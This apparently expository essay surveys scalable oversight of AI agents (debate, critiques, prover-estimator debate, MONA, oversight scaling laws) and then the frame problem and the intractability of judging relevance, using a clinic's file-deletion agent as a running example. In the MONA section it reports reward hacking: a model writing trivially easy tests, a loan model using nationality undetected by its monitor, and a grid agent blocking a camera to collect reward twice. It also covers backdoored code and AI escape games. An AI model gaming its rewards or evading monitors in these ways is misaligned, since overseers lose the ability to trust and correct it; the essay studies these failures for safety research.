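*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a possible reason for the mixed results. A strong model solved coding and logic problems and argued for its answers. Another copy of the same model acted as a critic and could agree or disagree, and a weaker model judged whether each answer was correct. The table compares this setup with one without a critic. The last column uses an average of two $F_1$ scores, one for correct answers and one for incorrect ones.

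| Strong model and judge | Problems the strong model solves | Problems the judge solves | Change from adding a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B, code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B, code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B, code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, logic | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5, logic | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |

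The two small changes could be due to chance. The critic was better than the judge at solving problems in every pair, but debate helped only when the critic was also better at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In the pairs without a gain, judges checked much less after a critic had spoken. Where debate did help, it mostly stopped judges from approving wrong answers, which is what a monitor needs most.

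Five pairs is a small sample, and Elasky and colleagues present their explanation as a hypothesis. Their problems also had answers that a program could check, unlike most open-ended plans. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review, still describes the evidence for debate as mainly theoretical and says it is too early to rank oversight methods for working agents.

### Critiques without a debate

Elasky and colleagues found that a single critique gave most of the benefit and that later rounds of argument made no measurable difference. Jan Leike, an AI safety researcher, explains in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that critiques are attractive because confirming a bug that a model has pointed out is much easier than finding it in a large program. Christiano makes the same argument in reply to Wentworth.

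According to Elasky and colleagues, earlier studies found that critiques written by models helped people find faults in summaries and code, but the critiques sometimes included faults that didn't exist. Larger models were better critics, but their work was harder to criticise. So as agents improve, a monitor will need better critics to find faults as well as it does now.

*Critique-RL* (2025) reports that ordinary training made a critic's feedback more helpful but did not properly improve its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and proposes training the two skills in separate stages. Helpful feedback may be enough for revising a plan, but a monitor needs to tell right from wrong to judge one.

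A weak model's critiques can help train a stronger model. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a weak model criticises a stronger model's answers, and the stronger model revises them. Because some critiques mislead, the training keeps a critique only if it is relevant and useful and the revised answer is correct. This filter works only when somebody can check the revised answer. For the clinic's plan, people may not know whether it is acceptable until a patient asks for a missing record.

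### When neither side can find the flaw

Debate has a weakness called the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose the agent divides its claim about the image format into 30 difficult technical claims, one of which is false. An honest opponent may know that the argument contains a mistake but be unable to find it, so the judge sees an argument that nobody has refuted.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the opponent's task. One model, the prover, divides a claim into smaller ones. Its opponent, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability of being true. The prover must then choose one of these probabilities and argue that it is too high or too low. The debate continues on that claim until it reaches a question small enough for a person to answer.

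The estimator no longer has to find the flaw. If it gives each of the 30 claims a probability of 97%, and they are independent, the probability that all of them are true is

$$0.97^{30} \approx 40\%,$$

which is too low to accept the argument. To save the argument, the prover would have to show that particular estimates are wrong. If it doesn't know where the flaw is either, it can't reliably do that.

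Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover with a comparable amount of computation. An honest prover can also win, but only if it can find a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't change much when the probabilities of its parts change slightly. The 30-claim argument isn't stable, because raising each claim's probability from 97% to 99% raises the probability that all of them are true from 40% to 74%. The method would therefore reject it even if every claim were true. A better argument would offer overlapping evidence, such as many tests of the format, so that no single claim mattered much.

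The method errs in the safe direction, since it rejects some true arguments to avoid accepting false ones. But the result is a theorem about idealised debaters, and it assumes that people answer the small questions reliably. An earlier preprint also had an error in the main theorem's definition of stability, which the July 2026 version corrects.

### Rewarding steps that make sense in advance

Debate tries to help an overseer to understand more plans. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, instead trains an agent to make plans that the overseer already understands. It changes reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. Ordinarily, the agent learns to choose each step $i$ to maximise its reward $r_i$ plus later rewards, which a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 may discount:

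$$r_i + \sum_{j > i} \gamma^{\,j-i} r_j.$$

This encourages any early step that leads to high rewards later, even if it does so by corrupting the way people measure success. MONA replaces the later rewards with an approval score $a_i$, so the agent maximises

$$r_i + a_i.$$

The overseer gives this score by judging how useful the step will be for the rest of the task, without seeing the step's results. The agent can still learn long plans, but only by learning which steps the overseer expects to be useful.

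Farquhar and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in three small environments. In one, a language model wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program, and earned a reward if the program passed those tests. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on proper tests it hadn't seen. With MONA, the measured reward was lower, but the programs were better.

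In another environment, a model summarised loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then used its summaries to decide on the applications. The data were biased so that using nationality would raise the reward. Both kinds of training produced summaries that passed a monitor for mentions of nationality. But when the researchers changed only the nationality in an application, the ordinarily trained model often changed its decision, while the MONA model didn't. The third environment was a simple grid where an agent earned a reward for pushing a block into a hole. The ordinarily trained agent learned to block the camera so that it could push in two blocks and collect the reward twice, while the MONA agent pushed in one.

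In the loan test, the advantage disappeared when the approval came from running the rest of the task and looking at the result, and the model learned to exploit that result. The overseer therefore has to judge in advance whether a step seems sensible, which is hard when the agent knows more than the overseer.

MONA doesn't prevent a harmful single step that the overseer approves. An overseer who had never heard of the retention law would reward deleting unread files, and the agent would learn to propose it. MONA also keeps the agent from learning good plans that nobody understands. Farquhar and colleagues say that AlphaGo's move 37 would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA. They think the method is probably unnecessary for early-2025 systems and developed it for much more capable ones.

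### How wide a gap can oversight cross?

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how the chance of successful oversight falls as the capability gap grows. They treated oversight as a game between a guard and a stronger model trying to get past it. Each model received Elo ratings, the system used in chess, for its skill in each role. If the guard's rating is $E_G$ and the other model's is $E_H$, the guard wins with probability

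$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}.$$

A guard wins 50% of the time against an opponent with the same rating, and about 9% of the time against one rated 400 points higher. Engels and colleagues then related skill in each game to a general rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of different models. The table gives their estimates for a 400-point gap in general rating.

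| Game | What the guard has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the secret killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the right side after a debate | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot hidden behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

The judge in Debate learned almost nothing, because its 51.7% score, though the highest, is barely above the 50% expected from guessing. In the other games, a guard that acted at random would almost never win.

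The estimates allow for help from models of intermediate strength. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next, and every step has to succeed. If each of five steps succeeded 95% of the time, all five would succeed about 77% of the time. The estimates already use the best number of steps for each game, so adding more intermediate models would not improve the results for any of the four games at this gap. A single step can be best when the stronger side has the advantage even against an equally capable guard.

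The games also differ in which side benefits from greater intelligence. In Debate and Wargames, smarter guards did better, while smarter opponents gained little. In Backdoor Code, intelligence helped the attackers more, mainly because smarter attackers more often wrote backdoors that worked, though these were no harder to spot. A check that improves with the monitor is therefore a better choice for the clinic than one that mostly helps a smarter agent.

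The percentages come from lines fitted to the results of simple games. The models in those games were prompted to deceive and are now old. The gap is a difference in how much people like two models' chat answers, which may be a poor guide to which model knows more about medical scans.

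## Why is it hard to tell which facts bear on a plan?

A monitor can have every fact it needs to judge a plan and still fail to use the one that matters. Researchers first met a narrow version of this difficulty in the 1960s, when they tried to describe actions in formal logic, and called it the frame problem. Philosophers later used the same name for the wider problem of how a person or program finds the relevant facts. Logicians have largely solved the narrow problem, but philosophers still disagree about the wider one.

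### What an action leaves alone

In 1969 the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes tried to prove in logic that one person could start a conversation with another by looking up a number and dialling it. They wrote down that the caller had a telephone and a phone book, that the other person was at home, and what dialling would do. This wasn't enough for a proof, because the caller's telephone could still have disappeared while he was looking up the number. They had to add that people who look up a number still have their telephones afterwards.

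The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* has a simpler example. A program knows that painting an object changes its colour and that moving an object changes its position. Someone paints a red object blue and then moves it from the house to the garden. The program can prove that the object is in the garden, but it can't prove that the object is blue, because moving it might have changed its colour. To close this gap, somebody has to add a frame axiom, a statement that an action leaves some property unchanged. If $\text{do}(a, s)$ is the situation that results from action $a$ in situation $s$, the missing axiom is

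$$\text{Colour}(x, c, s) \rightarrow \text{Colour}(x, c, \text{do}(\text{move}(x, p), s)).$$

It means that if $x$ has colour $c$ before someone moves it to $p$, it has colour $c$ afterwards.

Most actions leave most properties unchanged, so nearly every pair of an action and a property needs its own axiom to state this. With 100 actions and 1,000 properties, there could be up to 100,000 axioms. Brachman and Levesque (2005) count about twice as many, because they use separate axioms for true properties staying true and false ones staying false. A single axiom such as "blue things stay blue" would be much shorter, but it is wrong if somebody can paint things red.

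### Side effects and sea monsters

One early approach was to assume that an action changes only what its description lists. The planning models of Lindner and colleagues use this assumption, so nobody had to specify that pulling a lever doesn't move the men on the track. But an action's description rarely lists everything the action changes. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), imagines carrying a turkey sandwich to the table on a plate. If the description of carrying mentions only the plate, a program using this assumption will infer that the turkey is still in the kitchen.

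Finding such indirect effects is the ramification problem. A designer can add a rule that things on a plate move with the plate, but a general rule about what must be true doesn't always determine what an action causes. Suppose a lamp is on exactly when two switches are both up. The first switch is down and the second is up, so the lamp is off. If someone flips the first switch up, the rule allows the lamp to come on, but it also allows the lamp to stay off and the second switch to drop by itself. Both outcomes satisfy the rule, and each involves one change besides the flip. People know the lamp will come on, but only because they know that switches control lamps and not the other way round. Logicians therefore had to add information about causes to such rules.

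The qualification problem concerns everything that could prevent an action from working. Dennett quotes McCarthy's account of it, which uses an old puzzle. Three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. McCarthy imagines giving this puzzle to someone who suggests walking half a mile upstream and crossing by a bridge. The puzzle doesn't mention a bridge, but it doesn't rule one out. If McCarthy excludes bridges, the person suggests a helicopter. When McCarthy explains the usual solution, the person objects that the boat might leak or have no oars and, after McCarthy has dealt with that, that a sea monster might swallow it.

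Nobody can finish this list in advance. McCarthy and Hayes found the same thing with their example of a telephone call, which would fail if someone had torn the page out of the phone book, the number was new, or the person being called had fallen ill. People assume that none of these things has happened unless they have a reason to think otherwise. A monitor needs to do the same, or it could never conclude that any plan would work.

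### The gun that unloads itself

Ordinary logic can't express "unless there is some reason to think otherwise", because it is monotonic: adding a premise never removes a conclusion. If a program has proved that the boat will carry two people across, learning that there are no oars doesn't cancel the proof. In the late 1970s and the 1980s, logicians developed non-monotonic logics, in which new information can cancel an old conclusion. McCarthy's version, circumscription, lets a program assume that as few abnormal things happen as its information allows. For the frame problem, he proposed a single rule to replace all the frame axioms:

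$$\text{True}(f, s) \wedge \neg\text{Ab}(f, a, s) \rightarrow \text{True}(f, \text{do}(a, s)).$$

A fact $f$ that is true before an action $a$ stays true unless the action affects it abnormally, which is what $\text{Ab}$ stands for.

Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, showed that this rule fails on a simple story, now called the Yale shooting problem. A person is alive. Someone loads a gun, waits and shoots him. The program is told that loading makes the gun loaded, and that shooting a loaded gun kills the person, which counts as an abnormal effect on his being alive. It is not told that waiting does anything. The program should conclude that he dies, but it can't, because two versions of the story each contain only one abnormality.

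| After this action | The expected story | The other story |
|---|---|---|
| Load | Alive, gun loaded | Alive, gun loaded |
| Wait | Alive, gun loaded | Alive, gun no longer loaded |
| Shoot | Dead | Alive |
| The one abnormality | Shooting ends his life | Waiting unloads the gun |

Every version of the story includes something abnormal. Either the gun stays loaded during the wait and the shot has an abnormal effect, or something abnormal during the wait leaves the gun unloaded. Under circumscription, the program accepts only what is true in every version with a minimal set of abnormalities. It therefore concludes only that the person is either alive or dead at the end, which follows without any information about guns. Hanks and McDermott found the same failure in two other non-monotonic logics.

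People prefer the first story because they follow events in order, and nothing unusual has to happen until the shot. Yoav Shoham turned this preference into a rule for choosing the version in which abnormal things happen as late as possible. The rule gives the right answer for the gun, but it fails in other cases. If someone parks a car in the morning and finds it gone in the evening, the rule implies that the thief came at the last possible moment. Hanks and McDermott also point out that if several years passed before the shot, it would be reasonable to assume the gun was no longer loaded.

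Their larger complaint was that circumscription had appealed to people because it offered a simple rule that works for any subject. If each subject needs its own rule for which abnormalities to prefer, someone has to justify that rule on other grounds, and the logic contributes little.

### Listing what can change each property

Raymond Reiter (1991), in *The frame problem in the situation calculus*, offered a solution in ordinary logic. Frame axioms go through the actions and state what each one leaves alone. Reiter went through the properties instead, and stated everything that can change each one. For a property $F$, let $\gamma_F^{+}(a, s)$ be the conditions under which action $a$ makes it true in situation $s$, and $\gamma_F^{-}(a, s)$ the conditions under which $a$ makes it false. The successor state axiom for $F$ is

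$$F(\text{do}(a, s)) \leftrightarrow \gamma_F^{+}(a, s) \vee \big(F(s) \wedge \neg\gamma_F^{-}(a, s)\big).$$

In words, the property is true after an action if and only if either the action made it true, or it was already true and the action did not make it false.

Brachman and Levesque use the example of being broken. An object breaks if it is fragile and someone drops it, or if a bomb explodes next to it, and a broken object becomes whole if someone repairs it. Leaving out who does the dropping and repairing, the axiom is

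$$\text{Broken}(x, \text{do}(a, s)) \leftrightarrow \big(a = \text{drop}(x) \wedge \text{Fragile}(x)\big) \vee \exists b\,\big(a = \text{explode}(b) \wedge \text{NextTo}(b, x, s)\big) \vee \big(\text{Broken}(x, s) \wedge a \neq \text{repair}(x)\big).$$

Suppose someone paints an unbroken vase. Painting is neither dropping nor exploding, and the vase wasn't broken before, so the program can prove that it still isn't broken. Nobody had to write an axiom saying that painting doesn't break things, or one for each of the other 96 actions that don't.

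The same method settles the Yale shooting problem. Two axioms are enough:

$$\text{Loaded}(\text{do}(a, s)) \leftrightarrow a = \text{load} \vee \big(\text{Loaded}(s) \wedge a \neq \text{unload}\big),$$

$$\text{Alive}(\text{do}(a, s)) \leftrightarrow \text{Alive}(s) \wedge \neg\big(a = \text{shoot} \wedge \text{Loaded}(s)\big).$$

The first axiom means that waiting can't unload the gun, so the gun stays loaded and the shot kills the person. The program doesn't have to choose between two accounts of what happens.

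For 1,000 properties, this takes 1,000 axioms instead of up to 100,000, plus about 100 more to state when each action is possible. The 1,000 axioms are longer than frame axioms, but not by much if few actions affect each property. If five actions affect each property, the whole set contains about 5,000 conditions.

The saving is in what people have to write, which *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus* (Thielscher, 1999) separates from the work the program has to do. To compute the complete state after each of 20 actions, a program still has to apply 1,000 axioms 20 times, mostly to confirm that nothing has changed. Thielscher's alternative describes how each action updates the whole state, so the program can carry over whatever the action doesn't change without examining it.

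Reiter's subtitle described his method as "A simple solution (sometimes)". One limit is that the method assumes the list of actions that affect each property is complete. Suppose someone fills a vase with water and leaves it outside on a freezing night. The axiom above doesn't mention frost, so the program will prove that the vase is still whole in the morning. Without frame axioms, it couldn't have reached any conclusion about the vase. The completeness assumption makes the method useful, but it also lets the program prove false conclusions when the designer overlooks a cause.

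According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, logicians have since extended such solutions to harder cases, including simultaneous actions and actions with uncertain results, and the logical frame problem is "more-or-less solved". These solutions let a program reason from a description of the world, but they don't determine what the description should include.

### Three robots and a bomb

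Dennett introduced the wider problem with a story about three robots. Each needs its spare battery, which is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. The first robot, R1, works out that it can get the battery by pulling the wagon out of the room. R1 knows that the bomb is also on the wagon, but it doesn't work out that the bomb will come too, and the bomb goes off.

Its designers build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans. It proves that pulling the wagon out won't change the colour of the walls. The bomb goes off while it is proving that the wheels will turn more times than the wagon has wheels. The designers then build R2D1, which labels each consequence as relevant or irrelevant so that it can ignore the irrelevant ones. R2D1 is still outside the room, adding thousands of consequences to its list of things to ignore, when the bomb goes off.

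R1 had the fact it needed but didn't use it, and R1D1 would have reached it eventually. R2D1's mistake is the most instructive because its test for relevance seems to be what R1D1 lacked, yet the test saves no work, since R2D1 has to examine a consequence before it can label it. Dennett cites a related point from the AI researcher Marvin Minsky that an axiom in ordinary logic can only add conclusions. Axioms about relevance therefore leave the useless conclusions in place and add more about their irrelevance.

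Better knowledge of the world wouldn't have saved R1D1 either. Dennett supposes that it knows the exact probability of every effect of its plan. It believes with probability 0.7864 that the wheels will make an audible noise, with probability 0.999996 that the room will contain no live elephants, and with probability 0.997 that the bomb will stay on the wagon. It still has to pick out the belief about the bomb from all the others. Dennett therefore rejects the view that the frame problem is just the old philosophical problem of how to predict the future from the past.

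People constantly pick out the facts that bear on a plan without noticing. Someone who makes a sandwich at midnight relies on knowing that mayonnaise doesn't dissolve knives and that opening the fridge won't cause a nuclear explosion, but never considers either fact. They would react, though, if they learned that the turkey was poisoned. Dennett asked how a mechanism could ignore nearly all its stored information and yet respond to the few facts that matter.

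One proposal at the time was to store stereotypes of common situations, which Minsky called frames (unrelated to frame axioms) and Roger Schank called scripts. A stereotype of a restaurant meal, for example, would include a menu, a waiter and a bill, and would determine what a program looked for and what it took for granted. Dennett accepts that such programs do well when events fit their stereotypes. When events don't fit, the programs usually can't recover, and a designer has to add a new provision for each failure. He compares their behaviour to that of insects whose fixed routines have failed.

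Some philosophers think that Dennett and others stretched the term "frame problem" too far. Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, describes the philosophical objections that go by this name as "merely superficially related". Dennett apologised to McCarthy and Hayes for borrowing the term. The two problems do differ. Reiter's axioms would have saved R1 if a designer had included the rule that things on a wagon move with it, but they wouldn't have helped R1D1 decide which of its thousands of provable conclusions to prove first.

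### Could anything be relevant?

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in the 1980s that a designer can't safely limit the search by subject, for example by having a robot that plans to move a wagon consider only facts about wagons and rooms. He described the frame problem as "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". He compared everyday belief to science, where evidence for a theory can come from anywhere. Tree rings, for instance, turned out to contain evidence about storms on the Sun. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fodor held that nothing can be ruled out in advance when someone works out the consequences of an action. He saw this as a fundamental barrier to explaining human thought as computation.

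Fodor asked how a system could identify bananas and mandolins as relevant to its task. The ability to search large collections quickly doesn't solve this problem. A search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second, but only after somebody types in the two words.

Fodor also attacked the assumption that most things stay the same when someone acts. He made up a property, being a "fridgeon", which every particle has whenever his fridge is switched on. Switching off the fridge therefore changes every particle in the universe. Reiter's method handles this easily, because logicians can describe the change in one line. But the example shows that "most things don't change" is true only for a sensible choice of properties, and Fodor asked what makes a choice sensible.

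Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who criticised AI from the 1960s onwards, argued that what matters about an action depends on the situation. If a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard to make tea, it matters that the cup can now be filled. If the robot is cleaning the cupboard, it matters that the shelf under the cup is now exposed. A programmer could write one rule for making tea and another for cleaning, but the robot would then need to recognise which situation it was in. To do that, it would have to pick out the relevant features, and which features are relevant depends on the wider situation. Each rule for choosing what matters therefore needs another rule for choosing when to apply it, and Dreyfus saw no reason why this should end.

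Drew McDermott, who had helped devise the Yale shooting problem, answered such worries by saying that people miss relevant facts too. Novice chess players, for example, overlook consequences they had enough information to foresee. He concluded that a robot could stop searching at some reasonable point and accept occasional mistakes. Fodor replied that this doesn't solve the problem, because someone still has to say which facts the robot should consider before it stops. I think the two points are compatible. McDermott lowered the standard a solution has to meet, and Fodor argued that nobody had described a method that meets even the lower standard.

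Dreyfus blamed this difficulty on the assumption that intelligent behaviour depends on stored descriptions of the world. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, takes up this diagnosis and looks to robots that respond directly to their surroundings. Language models don't store their knowledge as a list of sentences, so Dreyfus's argument doesn't apply to them in the same way as it did to the programs of his time. But some philosophers argue that the frame problem arises for neural networks too, and it is still disputed whether any computation can solve it.

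### How would a monitor think of the retention law?

The clinic's agent plans to delete every file that nobody has read for two years. If somebody has already connected deletion with the law, a successor state axiom is enough to catch the problem:

$$\text{InBreach}(\text{do}(a, s)) \leftrightarrow \text{InBreach}(s) \vee \exists f\,\big(a = \text{delete}(f) \wedge \text{PatientRecord}(f) \wedge \neg\text{Expired}(f, s)\big).$$

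A program with this axiom and a list of the files can prove that the plan would put the clinic in breach of the law. But someone had to think of the law before writing the axiom. Without the axiom, the program has no property called "in breach", so its proof that the plan lowers the bill and causes no other problems would look complete.

A monitor also can't find the retention law by checking whether a fact would change the verdict. It can check the law only after retrieving it, and if it checked every fact it had stored, it would get stuck sorting through irrelevant ones, as R2D1 did.

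A search engine would quickly find the law if the monitor searched for "how long must a clinic keep patient records". But the plan mentions unread files, a storage provider and a contract, and searching for those would mostly turn up prices. A stereotype, such as a checklist for medical organisations, would work better, because the law would surely be on it and the monitor would only have to notice that its user is a clinic.

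Checklists cover the facts that often matter, but they can miss a fact that rarely does. Suppose the unread files contain no patient records, only staff rotas from years ago, which the clinic is normally free to delete. But a former nurse is suing the clinic for unpaid overtime, and the rotas are the only evidence of the hours she worked. Whether the plan is acceptable then depends on the lawsuit, which has nothing to do with storage, patients or the price of either provider.

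## Is judging relevance tractable?

The philosopher Seager uses the name "Generalized Frame Problem" for difficulties such as thinking of the retention law or the nurse's lawsuit, and treats the relation "*x* is relevant to *y*" as central to them. We need to define this relation precisely before we can work out how much computation it takes to judge whether it holds.

Let $V$ be the statement that a plan is unacceptable and $K$ everything the monitor knows so far. A fact $f$ is relevant to $V$, given $K$, if

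$$P(V \mid K, f) \neq P(V \mid K).$$

This definition counts any fact that shifts the probability that the plan is unacceptable, whereas the earlier one required the fact to reverse the verdict. The change suits a monitor that is uncertain. Suppose the monitor assigns a 40% probability that the unread files include patient records and, independently, a 50% probability that some law protects such records. The plan is unacceptable if and only if both are true, so the probability that it is unacceptable is 20%. Learning that the law exists raises this to 40%, learning that the files include patient records raises it to 50%, and learning both raises it to 100%. The monitor can therefore identify each fact as relevant by testing it alone. But almost any fact might shift the probability slightly, so a practical monitor also needs a minimum shift below which it ignores a fact.

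### Testing a fact and finding one

Testing whether a given fact is relevant takes the monitor one comparison. Finding the relevant facts in a store of ten million takes ten million comparisons, which a computer making a thousand per second would finish in under three hours. This is slow but feasible, because the time grows in proportion to the number of facts.

Judging relevance is difficult because some facts matter only in combination. Suppose an agent plans to delete the older of two folders, A and B, one of which contains protected records. The monitor doesn't know which folder is older or which one has the records, so the probability that the plan is unacceptable is 50%. Learning only that A is older leaves the probability at 50%, and so does learning only that A has the records. Learning both raises it to 100%. A monitor that tested each fact separately would therefore discard both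 as irrelevant.

The monitor could also test pairs of facts. Forty facts form 780 pairs, which it could easily test, but a fact may matter only alongside two others, and forty facts form 9,880 triples and $2^{40}$, or about $10^{12}$, subsets of all sizes. A store of ten million facts contains about $5 \times 10^{13}$ pairs, which would take the monitor about 1,600 years to test at a thousand per second. This search counts as tractable by the usual definition, because the number of pairs grows only with the square of the store's size, but it would take too long for the clinic.

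These numbers rule out testing every combination, but a program with information about how the facts are connected might be able to skip most of the combinations.

### Reading relevance off a causal graph

A causal graph has a point for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. Part of the clinic's graph might be

$$\text{Records} \rightarrow \text{Breach} \leftarrow \text{Law}, \qquad \text{Breach} \rightarrow \text{Unacceptable}.$$

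Information can pass along a chain of arrows unless a variable in the chain is already known. For example, once it is known that the plan breaches the law, learning more about the records does not help the monitor predict the verdict. Likewise, information can pass between two effects of a common cause unless that cause is known. It passes between two causes of a common effect only if the effect, or something that follows from it, is known. If the clinic is known to be in breach, for instance, ruling out one possible cause makes the others more likely.

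With these rules, a program can start at the verdict and follow every open path. Any variable it doesn't reach is irrelevant, whatever the probabilities are. The search takes linear time, so a graph with 10,000 variables and 50,000 arrows needs about 100,000 steps. It also solves the problem of the two folders, because the folders' age and contents both have arrows leading to the verdict. The search finds both, even though neither shifts the probability alone.

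What the sweep finds is only possible relevance. To learn whether a variable really shifts the probability, the monitor has to calculate the probabilities, and Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that calculating them exactly is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the 3SAT puzzles about switches and conditions. Even testing a single fact can be that hard. Take any 3SAT puzzle, set its switches at random, and let $q$ be the chance that the result is a solution. Let $f$ be the fact that a fair coin landed heads, and let $V$ be true exactly when the coin landed heads and the switches solve the puzzle. Then

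$$P(V \mid f) = q, \qquad P(V) = \tfrac{q}{2}.$$

These differ only if $q$ is above zero, that is, only if the puzzle has a solution. A program that always tested relevance quickly and exactly would therefore solve every 3SAT puzzle quickly.

This is also a worst-case result. If the graph branches like a tree and each variable has only a few direct causes, the calculation is fast. Realistic graphs are more interconnected. *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations* (van Rooij, Wright and Wareham, 2012) quotes the cognitive scientist Nick Chater and colleagues, who favour probabilistic models of the mind but accept that full calculations with them become intractable on real-world problems.

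Obtaining the graph is the bigger difficulty. Ten variables can form about $4 \times 10^{18}$ causal graphs. Data can rule out many of them, but only for variables that somebody thought to record. If the clinic's graph has no variable for lawsuits, the sweep will miss the nurse's claim, even though it quickly and correctly reports everything relevant in the graph.

### Does a monitor have to be alive?

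Some researchers think no program could ever draw such a graph for itself. As background to their view, *Relevance Realization and the Emerging Framework in Cognitive Science* (Vervaeke, Lillicrap and Richards, 2012) argues that explaining how minds pick out what is relevant is a pervasive problem in cognitive science. Vervaeke's early answer was broadly economic. An agent divides its limited resources among competing goals by letting opposed strategies compete, such as exploring new options and exploiting familiar ones, and a computer could do that. But *Naturalizing relevance realization* (Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, 2024), which Vervaeke co-wrote, criticises the economic account as computational and claims that no algorithm can capture relevance completely.

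Jaeger and colleagues' main argument concerns heuristics, rules of thumb that usually work. To apply one, an agent needs a goal, a set of options and a way to recognise that the situation is of the right kind. They argue that an agent can have these only if it has already picked out the relevant features, which was the original problem. Searching for the right features would lead to a regress like the one Dreyfus described. They add that nobody can list in advance every feature of the world that might matter, and that the features that do matter have no property in common.

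In their view, living things escape this problem because they have needs. An organism must keep producing and repairing itself or die, so some things are good for it and others bad. A paramecium and a porpoise both live in water, but the paramecium has to drill through it as if it were syrup, while the porpoise has to deal with how it flows. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, argues that an algorithm has no such needs, gets its goals from people, and exists in a "small world" where everything is already well defined.

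The regress is a problem for a program that makes every choice by searching, but a chain of choices can end in a fixed response. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) gives the example of an animal that spits out a bitter berry. The animal doesn't have to work out that bitterness is relevant to its survival, because natural selection has already linked the taste to the response. Training can build such responses into a program too. Jaeger and colleagues could answer that a fixed response is no use in a truly new situation. That is often true, but it is often true for animals as well.

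Jaeger and colleagues argue that organisms aren't algorithms, because organisms grasp what is relevant and no algorithm can capture relevance completely. This follows only if organisms grasp relevance completely, and they don't. The clinic's manager, for example, has never thought of the retention law. They also accept that an algorithm can mimic the process superficially. The clinic only needs to know whether the mimicry is good enough, and the argument from Jaeger and colleagues doesn't address that.

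The verdict depends on what patients and nurses need, so it is also odd to look for the answer in the monitor's own needs. Heylighen agrees that relevance depends on values, that an intelligence without values would be overwhelmed by possible considerations, and that language models have no drives of their own. But he argues that they absorb human values from their training text, and that this lets them focus on what is relevant. This argument is conceptual and needs testing.

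### Do heuristics make the problem easier?

Sperber and Wilson (1996), in *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory*, ask how a mind without foreknowledge of relevance can at least have "non-arbitrary expectations" of it. This is a more modest question, and fallible heuristics might be enough to form such expectations. Murray Shanahan and Bernard Baars proposed that many specialised processes work in parallel and compete for attention, and the winner sends its result to all the others. No central program then has to examine every fact. A process that handles legal risks could react to the word "delete" while the rest of the system is still adding up prices. Peter Carruthers similarly divides the mind into many modules that each do a manageable job, and Richard Samuels has defended heuristics by arguing that they can be right nearly all the time.

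van Rooij and colleagues reply that a heuristic doesn't make an intractable problem tractable. It solves a different problem, whose answers are sometimes the same. They prove several versions of this, all on the standard assumption that no fast method exists for NP-hard problems:

- Suppose a fast heuristic gave wrong answers on only a finite number of inputs. A programmer could store the right answers to those inputs in a table, and the table and the heuristic together would be a fast exact method. Since there can't be one, the heuristic must fail on infinitely many inputs.
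- Suppose the heuristic's answer were always close to the right one. In a puzzle with 100 switches, say it never had more than three of them wrong. Only 166,751 settings are that close to its answer, so a program could check them all and pick the best. That would again be a fast exact method, so some answers must be further off.
- Suppose a toolbox of heuristics always contained one that gave the right answer. There would still be no fast way to tell which one it was.

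Lowering the standard doesn't always make the problem tractable either. Van Rooij and colleagues point out that, as far as anyone knows, puzzles like 3SAT stay intractable even if the program only has to determine whether a solution exists and be right more often than a coin toss. Other lower standards are tractable, but only up to a point. When every condition involves three different switches, a program can quickly meet seven eighths of the conditions, but Johan Håstad proved that guaranteeing any fixed share above that is NP-hard, even for puzzles in which all the conditions can be met. Restricting the inputs can work better than lowering the standard. If no condition involves more than two switches, a program can quickly determine whether all the conditions can be met.

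People sometimes defend a theory of the mind by saying that we only behave as if we had computed the best answer. van Rooij, Kwisthout and Wright examine five versions of this defence and conclude that none avoids the need for a tractable computation. Another defence is that evolution gave us the right heuristics. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues answer that this only moves the difficulty to evolution, which had to find those heuristics. Similarly, training may give a monitor good heuristics, but if finding the best ones is intractable, more training can't guarantee that the monitor will get them.

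Van Rooij and colleagues are criticising explanations of human thought. In their view, a theory must be wrong if it implies that people compute something intractable. Someone who builds a monitor isn't trying to explain human thought and can accept some errors. "Infinitely many" errors may also be very rare. For example, there are infinitely many powers of ten, but only seven among the first million whole numbers. So the proofs don't show how often a monitor would miss a relevant fact in the plans that clinics really produce. They do rule out a guarantee that it never will, which matters most when an agent is looking for cases the monitor gets wrong.

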